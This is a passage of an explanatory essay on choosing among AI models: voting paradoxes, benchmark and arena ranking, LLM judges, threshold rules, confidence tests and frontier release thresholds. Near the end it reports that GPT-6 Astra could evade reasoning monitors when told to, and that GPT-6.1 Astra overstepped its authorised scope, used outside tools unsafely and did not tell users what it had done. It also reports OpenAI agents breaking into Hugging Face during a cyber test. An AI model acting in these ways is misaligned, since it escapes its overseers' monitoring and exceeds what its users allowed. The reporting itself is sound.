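The result is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order, and 1 if the disagreements cancel out so that all the rank sums are equal. The company's five rank sums run from 7 to 11, so S is 10 and the diversity is 1 − 120/1,080, or 0.89. Three criteria that ranked the models at random would average about 0.67, so the company's criteria disagree more than random rankings would on average.

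To test the eleven win-rate benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt took the top 20% of models and searched the other 80% for the additions that would most change the order at the top. In over half of the benchmarks, they could move at least one top model by half the possible distance or more. Diversity correlated at 0.61 with the share of pairs that changed order and at 0.50 with the largest change of rank.

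Adding models can't change the order in the seven benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt instead replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones and searched for the proportions that changed the ranking most. The correlations were stronger, at 0.96 and 0.77. OpenLLM was the most diverse of the three benchmarks with detailed figures. Replacing at most half of the answers in each of its tasks could reverse the order of 13% of model pairs and move one model about 45 places out of 100.

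Zhang and Hardt call replacing a task's answers with random ones an irrelevant change, because random answers don't favour any model. But replacing half of the answers halves the expected gaps between models on that task, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight. The test therefore shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A user with good reasons for particular weights may not mind that other weights would change the ranking.

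The evidence for win rates is also limited. Ten of the eleven benchmarks come from two families, HELM and its counterpart for image generators, HEIM. The seven HEIM benchmarks have 26 models each, so their top 20% is about five models, and a model that moves two places has moved half the possible distance. The searches looked for the added models that would change the rankings most, so an ordinary new model would usually change them less.

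Still, the trade-off makes sense, because a benchmark made of copies of one task would be perfectly stable but measure only one thing. The company could make its ranking more stable by replacing harmful compliance with a second test of task success, but the ranking would then not measure safety.

### Three ways round the theorem

The company can avoid Arrow's impossibility result if its criteria agree in a certain way, if it uses more information than rankings, or if it doesn't insist on ranking every model.

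Pairwise majority gives a transitive ranking when there is an odd number of criteria and the rankings are *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in one line so that each criterion has a best model and results on that criterion get worse with each step away from it in either direction. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed best at one end and accuracy best at the other.

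Gordienko and colleagues give an example with three OpenAI models, on questions about human ageing.

| Model, in order along the line | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 preview | 85.7 | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 83.4 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2 | 0.380 | 1.013 |

The preview, at the top of the line, is the most accurate model, GPT-3.5, at the bottom, is the fastest, and the model in the middle gives the shortest answers. The middle model beats each of the others on two of the three measures. It is more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster than the preview, and its answers are shorter than either model's.

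A, B and C can't form such a line because the model in the middle can't be last on any criterion, and each of the three is last on one. A is last on harmful compliance, B on cost and C on success.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from HELM, and the results were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them. This was true of 411 of the 415 combinations in which every metric measured accuracy, but only 1,015 of the 3,071 in which at least one measured speed or answer length. None of the metrics measured safety. The total also depends on how ties are broken. Reversing the alphabetical tie-breaking rule gave 1,342 combinations, and only 1,208 passed under both rules. So results were single-peaked most often when the metrics measured nearly the same thing, which is when a company least needs a rule for trade-offs.

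The second way is to use the sizes of the differences. A weighted score with fixed exchange rates gives a complete and transitive ranking, and adding E can't change the order of A and B. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the score uses more than the order on each criterion. But the company has to choose the exchange rates. A benchmark that averages percentages counts a point as worth the same on every task. Zhang and Hardt note that points may be easier to gain on some tasks than on others, and that a task with widely spread scores can largely determine the average.

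The third way is to stop asking for a complete ranking. Dominance does this, and it leaves A, B, C and D. Gordienko and colleagues suggest a procedure that keeps pairwise majority but asks less of it when necessary:

1. If the majority results form a complete and transitive ranking, report it.
2. If they don't, check whether one model beats every other.
3. If no model does, take the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside the group, and choose from that group by the application's priorities.

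They tried this on Jansen and colleagues' results for seven classifiers on 80 data sets. The first step gave a full ranking on 40 data sets, the second produced a single winner on another 21, and the third shortened the list on 18 of the remaining 19.

The third step can keep models that the company should drop. Among A, B, C and D, it shortlists A, B and C. If E is included, the shortlist must also contain E, because E beats A, and then D, because D beats E. All five models are then on the shortlist, even though C dominates E. The company should therefore remove dominated models before it counts majorities.

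### Judges whose own preferences form cycles

In the company's table, each criterion ranks the models consistently, and the cycle comes from combining the rankings. A cycle can also arise within a single judge's preferences. Developers often use a language model as a judge by showing it two answers to the same instruction and asking which is better. The judge may prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

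In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges on instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They showed each pair of answers in both orders to reduce the effect of position on the judge's choice. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' answers were inconsistent on 4% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality, and on 8% when all three were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was 21% to 23% in every case. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance.

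Both judges are now old models. The stronger one was much more consistent, so current models may be even more consistent, but that is a guess based on only two judges.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. The sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent, which matters because AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed baseline. The ranking changed with the choice of baseline, for example between Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus. When Xu and colleagues compared every pair of models and combined the results into one rating per model, the rank correlation with ratings based on people's votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

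Changing the judge's instructions seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work with six different prompts brought only limited improvement. A surer way to avoid cycles is to have the judge score each answer separately and then compare the average scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that this is always transitive, because numbers can't form a cycle. It also found that judges comparing pairs were more accurate when they reasoned step by step first, but produced more cycles. Consistency doesn't imply accuracy either, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

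### What a single arena rating assumes

Arenas turn people's votes on pairs of answers into one rating for each model. Most use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives model i a quality Rᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

An *Elo rating*, best known from chess, expresses the same idea on a different scale. The formula implies that odds multiply. If X beats Y with odds of 2 to 1, and Y beats Z with the same odds, X must beat Z with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

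Ratings therefore can't represent a cycle. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in 60% of the votes. If every pair gets the same number of votes, all three models receive the same rating, so the formula predicts 50% for each pair. If the arena shows X and Y together twice as often as each of the other pairs, X comes first and Y last, although nobody's preferences have changed. Like the company's three criteria, voters who care about different things can together produce a cycle even if each voter's preferences are consistent.

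A single rating also depends on the mix of prompts. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added redundant prompts to a test set, choosing them to hurt a particular model. The top model fell in the Elo ranking, while ratings based on game theory stayed the same.

These game-theoretic ratings treat the comparison as a game. Two players each choose one of the company's models in secret, and a player scores a point for every criterion on which their model is better. The best strategy is to choose A, B or C at random, each with a probability of one third. Adding E makes no difference, because a player does at least as well by choosing C instead. Nash averaging, one such method, is *clone-invariant*, which according to *Deviation Ratings* (2025) means that repeated entries don't affect the ratings of the others. But it gives the company no reason to prefer any one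 of A, B and C over the others.

Entering copies of a model can distort an arena's ranking even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the voters perfectly. Ratings come from a limited number of votes, so each extra copy gives its developer another chance of a lucky result (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*). If two developers compete with equally good models, each has a 50% chance of first place. If one of them enters a second copy, that developer's chance rises to about two thirds.

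Luck matters more when the differences between models are small. In the arena that Hays and colleagues studied, the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. A copy also changes the competition that the other models face, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect shrinks as the number of votes grows. The advantage from luck shrinks too and would disappear with unlimited votes, but the gain from variants under mean win rate would remain even if every measurement were exact.

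*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) also notes that Elo can be susceptible to clones, while under Ranked Pairs, a voting method, adding clones doesn't change the top model. Ranked Pairs accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. The method wouldn't settle the company's choice, because A, B and C beat one another by the same margin, so the winner would depend on how the company broke the tie.

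Developers can also test variants in private and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best of their scores would on average be about two standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues recommend that arenas publish every result and limit the number of private variants. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which also enters models in the arena.

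Even when an arena publishes everything, developers can still gain an advantage by entering public copies of a model. Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models when it submits them. If the votes put those models in a different order, the arena gives them all the lowest of their estimated scores. An extra copy brings almost no benefit, because the developer has to rank one copy below the other, and a lucky score for the lower-ranked copy doesn't count. In simulations, the method also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made mistakes in ranking their own models.

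## Threshold rules: limits, vetoes and good-enough choices

Managers may still agree on what they won't accept, even if they can't agree on exchange rates and find that A, B and C beat one another in a cycle. Suppose they require at least 75% success, at most 3% harmful compliance and a cost of at most $50 per 1,000 tasks. A complies with too many harmful requests, B costs too much, and C and E complete too few tasks. Only D meets all three requirements, although it loses to A, B and C by majority and no set of weights ranks it first.

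In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they often search only until they find one that is good enough. He called this *satisficing*. He also expected people to raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when the search keeps failing.

### Four ways to use the same limits

A company that has set its limits can use them in at least four ways:

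- It can test models one at a time and take the first that passes, which is closest to what Simon described.
- It can test every model and keep all that pass. These models form the *pass set*.
- It can go through the criteria one at a time, dropping the models that miss each limit, until one model is left.
- It can optimise one criterion and set limits on the others.

Taking the first model that passes reduces the amount of testing. If each candidate has a one in four chance of passing, the company tests about four models on average, even if 20 are on sale. But when several models would pass, the company's choice depends on which of them it tests first.

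Finding every option that passes takes more work but gives the company alternatives. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that finds every configuration of an AI workflow that meets an accuracy limit, then switches among them, using faster ones when many requests are waiting and more accurate ones when few are. In tests on two workflows, it found all the configurations that met the limit with 57.5% fewer evaluations on average than testing every configuration would require. The reduction reached 95.3% when the accuracy limit was tight.

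If the company applies every limit, elimination by criterion gives the pass set in any order. If it stops as soon as one model is left, the order can change which model that is. Suppose D isn't on sale. A company that checks success and then harmful compliance is left with B, while one that checks success and then cost is left with A. Neither model meets all three limits.

For the fourth rule, the company has to decide which criterion to optimise. With these limits, the decision makes no difference.

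| Aim | Limits on the other criteria | Models that meet them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success | Harm at most 3%, cost at most $50 | C, D, E | D |
| Lowest harmful compliance | Success at least 75%, cost at most $50 | A, D | D |
| Lowest cost | Success at least 75%, harm at most 3% | B, D | D |

Unlike a weighted score, this rule can select any undominated model. To select D, the company can set the limits on harm and cost at D's results and choose the model with the highest success rate. A model that met those limits and completed more tasks would dominate D, and no model does.

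This flexibility also makes the rule easy to abuse. Someone who wants the company to buy a particular model can propose limits that only that model meets. The managers should therefore set the limits before they see the results.

A limit on one criterion usually needs a second rule. Ignatov lists a hard budget among the common rules for choosing models, and notes that it doesn't determine which of the remaining options to pick. A budget of $50 excludes only B, so the company still has four models to choose from.

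### Vetoes

In a weighted score, B could make up for complying with 5% of harmful requests by being free. A 3% limit acts as a veto, because no saving can make up for exceeding it. *ComplAI* (2022) describes a system that applies such a veto to software release. It scores each model on several kinds of trustworthiness, and only models that meet the organisation's thresholds go into production.

A veto can also apply to the gap between two models, as in Bernard Roy's ELECTRE methods for comparing options. Suppose the company counts majorities as before, but no model may beat another whose harmful-compliance rate is more than two points lower. A no longer beats B, because A's rate is three points higher, and this breaks the cycle. B still beats C and C still beats A, which leaves B as the only one of the five models that no other model beats. But if the managers allowed a gap of three points,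 A would beat B again and the cycle would return.

### Three inferences that fail

*A model can rank first and still fail a limit.* C ranks first among the five models by mean win rate, and also when the company rescales each column and adds the results with equal weights. But C completes only 70% of its tasks, so it fails the limit on success. If the company shortlisted the top two models by rescaled score and then applied its limits, it would reject both C and B and conclude that no model was acceptable, although D passes.

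*A model that fails a threshold can still be better overall than one that passes.* D passes and A fails, but A's task success rate is 12 points higher and it costs $5 less, while its harmful compliance rate is 1.5 points higher. If a point of success is worth $2 and a point of harm avoided is worth $5, A has the higher weighted score. The managers may still have good reason to refuse A, for example if a customer's contract sets the 3% limit. In that case they are choosing D because they may not use A, and they should reconsider A if a filter brings its rate within the limit.

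There may be no model that meets all the limits, even if each limit is met by at least one model. Without D on the list, two models meet the success limit, three meet the limit on harmful compliance and three meet the cost limit. For each pair of limits, at least one model meets both, but no model meets all three.

| Limits applied | Models that pass without D |
|---|---|
| Success and harm | B |
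| Success and cost | A |
| Harm and cost | C, E |
| All three | None |

The heads of product, safety and finance could each show that their requirement was realistic, and any two of them could name a model that met both their requirements, even though no existing model met all three.

When nothing passes, the managers have to look for more candidates or relax a limit. Lowering the success limit to 70% would let in C, raising the harm limit to 4% would let in A, and raising the cost limit to $60 would let in B. To choose among these changes, they have to weigh five points of success against one point of harmful compliance or $10, which is the kind of trade-off the limits had let them avoid.

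### Good enough but needlessly worse

C, D and E all pass if the managers lower the success limit to 65%. A company that tests E first and stops there will deploy a model worse than C on every criterion.

This can still be sensible if testing is expensive, because the company doesn't know that C is better until it has tested C, and the improvement may not be worth the cost. The choice is harder to defend when the company already has both sets of results and C is just as easy to deploy.

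Philosophers have debated a similar question about ethics and rational choice. In the 1980s Michael Slote argued that a person may reasonably turn down a better option because the one they have is good enough. Ben Bradley later objected that theories like this can permit people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. On such a theory, if the company was about to switch from E to C at no cost, an employee would be allowed to cancel the switch because E was good enough.

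Part of the disagreement comes from using "satisficing" for two kinds of choice. Saving time is a reason to stop searching and accept less than the best. Knowingly choosing E when C is available and takes no extra effort needs a different justification, and the fact that E passes the threshold doesn't provide one. Some defenders of satisficing in ethics accept this and allow people to do less than the best only when the best would demand too much of them.

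The company can meet the objection by removing dominated models from the pass set. That leaves C and D, and the company keeps E on file in case C has an outage. But this step removes only the clearest cases. Suppose E's provider cuts its price to $19.90. C no longer dominates E, because E is now 10 cents cheaper, but choosing E would mean giving up two points of success and accepting one more point of harmful compliance. To rule E out, the company needs at least a rough view of what these differences are worth.

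### Does the order of the filters matter?

The company can apply its limits before or after removing dominated models. If both steps use the same criteria, the result is the same.

To see why, suppose that model x passes and model y dominates it. Then y is at least as good as x on every criterion, so y meets every limit that x meets and passes too. A passing model is therefore undominated within the pass set exactly when it is undominated on the full list. In either order, the company ends up with the passing models that no model on the full list dominates. With the success limit at 65%, these are C and D.

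The order can matter if the company sets a limit on a criterion that it ignores when it checks for dominance. Suppose it removes dominated models using only success and cost, which leaves A and C. Under the original limits, A then fails on harmful compliance and C fails on success, so no model is left. If the company had applied all three limits first, it would have found D, which passes them all.

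The same mistake can happen with requirements that nobody thinks of as criteria, such as storing customers' data in a certain country. The company can avoid it by applying these requirements before removing any dominated models.

### Cliffs, and the price of a stricter limit

A small difference in results can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a new model completes 95% of tasks for $20 but complies with 3.1% of harmful requests. It fails the 3% limit, while D passes despite a much lower success rate and more than twice the cost. In 1,000 harmful requests, the new model would comply with only one more than a model exactly at the limit.

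Some sharp cutoffs reflect a real limit. If the company has only $50 to spend per 1,000 tasks, it can't deploy a model that costs $51. A law or a contract can also make 3.1% very different from 3.0%. But if the managers chose 3% because it was a round number, they should discuss a near miss.

The managers should also check how far each limit can move before the answer changes. If the other two limits stay fixed, D is the only model that passes with any success limit above 70% and up to 78%, any harm limit from 2.5% to just under 4%, and any cost limit from $45 to just under $60. So the choice of D doesn't depend on the exact limits. If only a harm limit between 2.9% and 3.1% gave this result, they would need a strong reason for choosing 3%.

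Fixed limits affect developers as well as buyers. If the company rejects every model above 3% and ignores differences below that, a provider at 3.1% has a strong reason to improve and a provider at 2.9% has little. Digalakis and colleagues studied a mathematical model in which an organisation divides a limited budget among several qualities of an AI system, each with a required minimum. At the optimum, a quality stays at its minimum when it adds little value compared with how hard it is to improve.

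A simple case shows what a stricter minimum costs. Suppose a developer can afford any combination for which

capability² + safety² ≤ 1,

with both measured from 0 to 1, and values a gain in capability twice as much as an equal gain in safety. If the required safety level is 0.6, the developer does no more than that and reaches a capability of 0.8. Raising the minimum to 0.7 lowers capability to about 0.71, and raising it to 0.8 lowers capability to 0.6. The second increase costs more than the first.

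Digalakis and colleagues prove more generally that when the organisation spends its whole budget and a quality sits at its minimum, raising that minimum lowers every quality that lies between its own minimum and maximum. If the organisation has money to spare, it generally responds to the higher minimum by spending more.

This result assumes a smooth range of possible systems, but a buyer chooses from a list. If the company lowers its harm limit from 3% to 2.5%, nothing changes, but at 2.4% no model qualifies.

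### Limits combined with a learned score

ML Compass, the system that Digalakis and colleagues built on this theory, combines limits with an estimate of each model's value to its users. It works in four steps:

1. It reduces many test results to two or three broad measures, each scaled from 0 for the lowest score among the candidates to 1 for the highest.
2. It estimates which combinations of these measures are available at each level of cost.
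3. It learns from past ratings how the measures predict a good result for each type of user or task.
4. It discards the models that miss a limit and recommends the one with the highest value of U(x) − λc. Here U(x) is the predicted value of a model with measures x, c is its cost, and λ is the value the organisation would give up to save one unit of cost.

If no model meets the limits, the system reports this, and the organisation has to relax a limit or find more candidates.

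The first case study used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated 21 language models. These models date from 2023, so the results don't show which model to buy today. For the second, Digalakis and colleagues ran newer models on about 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench and scored the answers with criteria written by doctors. They used model size as a stand-in for cost.

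The learned predictions are only moderately accurate. Between a successful and an unsuccessful answer, the successful one gets the higher prediction about 67% of the time in PRISM and 71% in HealthBench, where guessing would give 50%.

For HealthBench, the system made one recommendation for each of 17 task types. The next table compares these with its recommendations when cost didn't matter and there were no limits. In the last row, each of three measures (knowledge and reasoning, efficiency, and ability to act as an agent) had to reach at least 0.33.

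| Setting | Task types with a changed recommendation | Task types for which it recommended gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | – | 6 |
| Small cost penalty | 1 | 5 |
| Large cost penalty | 13 | 0 |
| Small cost penalty and three limits | 11 | 13 |

These counts come from the appendix, and the main results list different models for one of the task types. Even so, a small cost penalty clearly had little effect on the recommendations, while a large penalty or a set of limits changed most of them.

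Compared with the small cost penalty alone, the limits lowered the recommended models' average predicted chance of success from 0.90 to 0.82 and raised their average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.52 to 0.89. A hospital should accept this only if the limits protect something that the predicted chance of success leaves out.

In one PRISM example, setting minimum scores changed the recommended model but barely lowered the predicted value. For one group of users, with a small cost penalty, the system first recommended oasst-pythia-12b, which had the lowest possible score on a measure that combines safety with general competence. When both measures had to reach 0.33, the system switched to llama-2-7b-chat, which was cheaper. The predicted value fell from 0.61 to 0.60.

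The study gives much weaker support for the claim that the system's recommendations are better. When the system had to choose one model for everyone in PRISM, with the small cost penalty, it recommended mistral-7b-instruct, which scored 0.54 after the penalty was subtracted. The main results compare this with 0.25 for the models that users most often preferred, an average that includes the very expensive GPT-4 for safety-focused users. But the appendix shows that cohere-command, the most popular model overall, also met the limits and would have scored 0.73 if everyone had used it. The system probably missed it because it used a typical cost for each group of similarly capable models, while the final scores used each model's own price. So the recommendations differ from a capability ranking partly because the cost estimates were rough.

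The way the study sets its limits also removes one advantage of threshold rules. A limit of 0.33 on a scale from the worst candidate to the best depends on which models are on the list. Suppose the company required a success rate at least halfway between its worst and best candidates. For the five models, that limit is 79%, and B passes with 80%. If a model with 96% success were added, the limit would rise to 82% and B would fail, although B hadn't changed.

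### One model or a mix

The company could split its requests equally among A, B and C instead of choosing one model. On average, this mix meets all three limits, although each model alone fails one. An even split between any two of them also passes.

| Equal shares of | Task success (%) | Harmful-compliance rate (%) | Cost ($ per 1,000 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 85 | 2.5 | 50 |
| A and C | 80 | 3.0 | 30 |
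| B and C | 75 | 1.5 | 40 |
| A, B and C | 80 | 2.33 | 40 |

If the limits apply to the mix, the company can send two thirds of requests to A and one third to B, which gives 86.7% success, 3.0% harmful compliance and a cost of $46.67. If every model has to meet the limits on its own, the company has to use D, which gives only 78% success.

The right reading depends on the purpose of each limit. A cost limit usually protects a budget, which depends only on the total bill, so the average is the right figure. A limit on harmful compliance may be meant to protect against people trying to get harmful help. If the company picks one of the three models at random for each request, someone who sends the same request five times has an 87% chance of reaching A at least once. Assigning each customer permanently to one model would stop this, but a third of customers would then have a model that complies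 with 4% of harmful requests.

An average can hide the same problem within a single model. If three quarters of the harmful test requests are for insults and the rest are for help with fraud, D could comply with 1% of the insult requests and 7% of the fraud requests and still average 2.5%. If the managers would reject a model that helped with 7% of fraud requests, they need a separate limit for fraud.

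### Showing that a model meets a limit

D's harmful-compliance rate of 2.5% is only an estimate, so its true rate could be above the limit. If a test of 1,000 harmful requests finds 25 harmful replies, that doesn't establish a rate below 3% at 95% confidence, because a model with a true rate of exactly 3% would give 25 or fewer about 20% of the time. If the test instead finds 100 harmful replies in 4,000 requests, the same 2.5% rate, a model at 3% would give 100 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The larger test lowers the highest rate consistent with the result, at one-sided 95% confidence, from about 3.5% to 2.9%.

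The company's own test had only 400 harmful requests, and D complied with 10. A model whose true rate was exactly 3%, the limit, would comply with 10 or fewer about a third of the time. A test of 400 requests can establish a rate below 3% only if the model complies with at most 6. B, whose rate is 1%, would pass that test 89% of the time. D's rate is so close to the limit that the test would need about 6,800 requests to give D an 80% chance of passing.

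The managers therefore have to choose a standard of proof as well as a limit. If they accept any model whose observed rate is 3% or less, a model whose true rate is slightly above 3% will pass almost half the time. If they require 95% confidence, they will often reject models that are good enough. The stricter standard makes sense when approving a bad model would do much more damage than rejecting a good one. If a model must pass the 95% test on every limit, the chance of approving one that violates any limit is 5% or less, as with the joint test for dominance.

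Testing many models weakens this protection. Suppose 20 models are all inadequate and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The risk is especially high for a company that keeps testing models until one passes. If every candidate were inadequate and the supply never ran out, the company would approve one after an average of 20 tests.

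The problem remains even if some candidates are adequate. If two adequate models each have an 80% chance of passing, the company can expect 1.6 adequate models and one inadequate model to pass, so more than a third of the models it approves would be inadequate.

The simplest remedy is to retest every model that passes, using new requests. An inadequate model then has a 0.25% chance of passing both tests by luck, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 5%. The requests must be new because a model that passed the old ones by luck would probably pass them again.

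Similar errors occur after deployment. *ComplAI* recommends checking whether the scores of models in production still meet the thresholds. Suppose the company tests D each month with 400 new harmful requests and withdraws D if it complies with more than 12. Even if D's true rate stays at 2.5%, it has about a 21% chance of failing in any month and a 94% chance of failing at least once in a year. The company could instead respond to a failure with a larger test, and withdraw D only if the rate in that test also exceeds the limit.

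## Thresholds in decisions to release frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, also use thresholds to decide what to release. Most of these thresholds concern disasters too rare to count in a test, such as a biological attack. A developer may still release a model that crosses one, whereas the company rejects any model that exceeds its 3% limit on harmful compliance.

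### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold can apply to the computing power used to train a model, to what the model can do, or to the harm it may cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how these differ and what each is good for.

| Threshold | What it limits | Example | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations performed in training | 10²⁵ operations, in the EU's AI Act | A first filter for models that need a closer look |
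| Capability | Dangerous things the model can do | Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | A trigger for stronger safeguards |
| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | At most a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people (invented) | A direct statement of how much risk is acceptable |

Training compute is easy to measure, and developers know it early, but it predicts harm poorly. Capability predicts harm better, though harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well prepared society is. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate risk reliably.

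Other industries do set risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight must not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk lies between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

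AI developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that twelve of them had published safety frameworks by 2025. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

### Crossing a threshold calls for safeguards

Under a capability threshold, a developer may release a model that is below the threshold, or one that is above it and has adequate safeguards. Rejecting every model above the threshold would lose benefits, because many dangerous skills are also useful. For example, a model that helps criminals find security flaws can also help the people who repair the software find them.

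When the limit on harm depends on what a model can do, a model can fail even if it dominates one that passes. This can't happen with fixed limits on success, harm and cost. Suppose a new version of B completes more tasks (85%) at the same cost and harmful-compliance rate, but can also break into well-protected computers. It dominates B in the company's table. If its developer's policy requires a harmful-compliance rate below 0.1% from any model with that skill, B can go on sale but the new version can't. A buyer who ignored that skill when checking for dominance would have discarded B and be unable to buy the new version.

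OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
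| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires strong security during development and, for the first two areas, safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

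OpenAI's earlier policy was worded more like an ordinary limit. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). A model can be dangerous without crossing CB-2. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 2026, is built around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and its decisions now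 depend partly on its competitors.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) leaves the levels to the developers that sign it. For each of four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation), a developer must define *risk tiers*. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer may add estimates of risk. It then explains how it uses the tiers to decide which risks are acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges every risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. (The Code also has a shorter route for models similar to one already accepted.)

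Each developer writes its own tiers, so two developers could judge the same model differently. OpenAI (2026) explains in its Frontier Governance Framework how its practices fit the Code and California's law, but keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

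Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer, and it turned an ordinary account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control.

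OpenAI released the model two days later, after judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The ordinary version refuses advanced cyber work. A small group of testers got access to the advanced cyber capabilities first, and an access programme for defenders was due to follow.

OpenAI kept the capability and restricted who could use it. It expected the safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately wants and to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. These interruptions could also lower the model's success rate for customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

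The record is less clear about the rule on halting development. In July, OpenAI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back its largest training run until 28 August. This was a partial halt. The framework requires a full halt for a Critical model that lacks specified safeguards, but OpenAI had not yet classed Astra as Critical, so it is debatable whether the rule applied.

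OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra a "Pareto improvement" over Sol because it handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. Astra therefore dominated Sol on those two criteria, but it was worse on a third, the ability of monitors to detect bad behaviour from the model's written reasoning. It revealed less incriminating information and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

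In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags depended on its written reasoning, weaker detection could explain part of the difference.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back for its behaviour

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when doing so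 was unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. By this account OpenAI's bar worked like a veto, because the gain in persistence did not make up for the model's failures to stay within scope and be honest. The reports give no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have accepted the same faults in a much more useful model.

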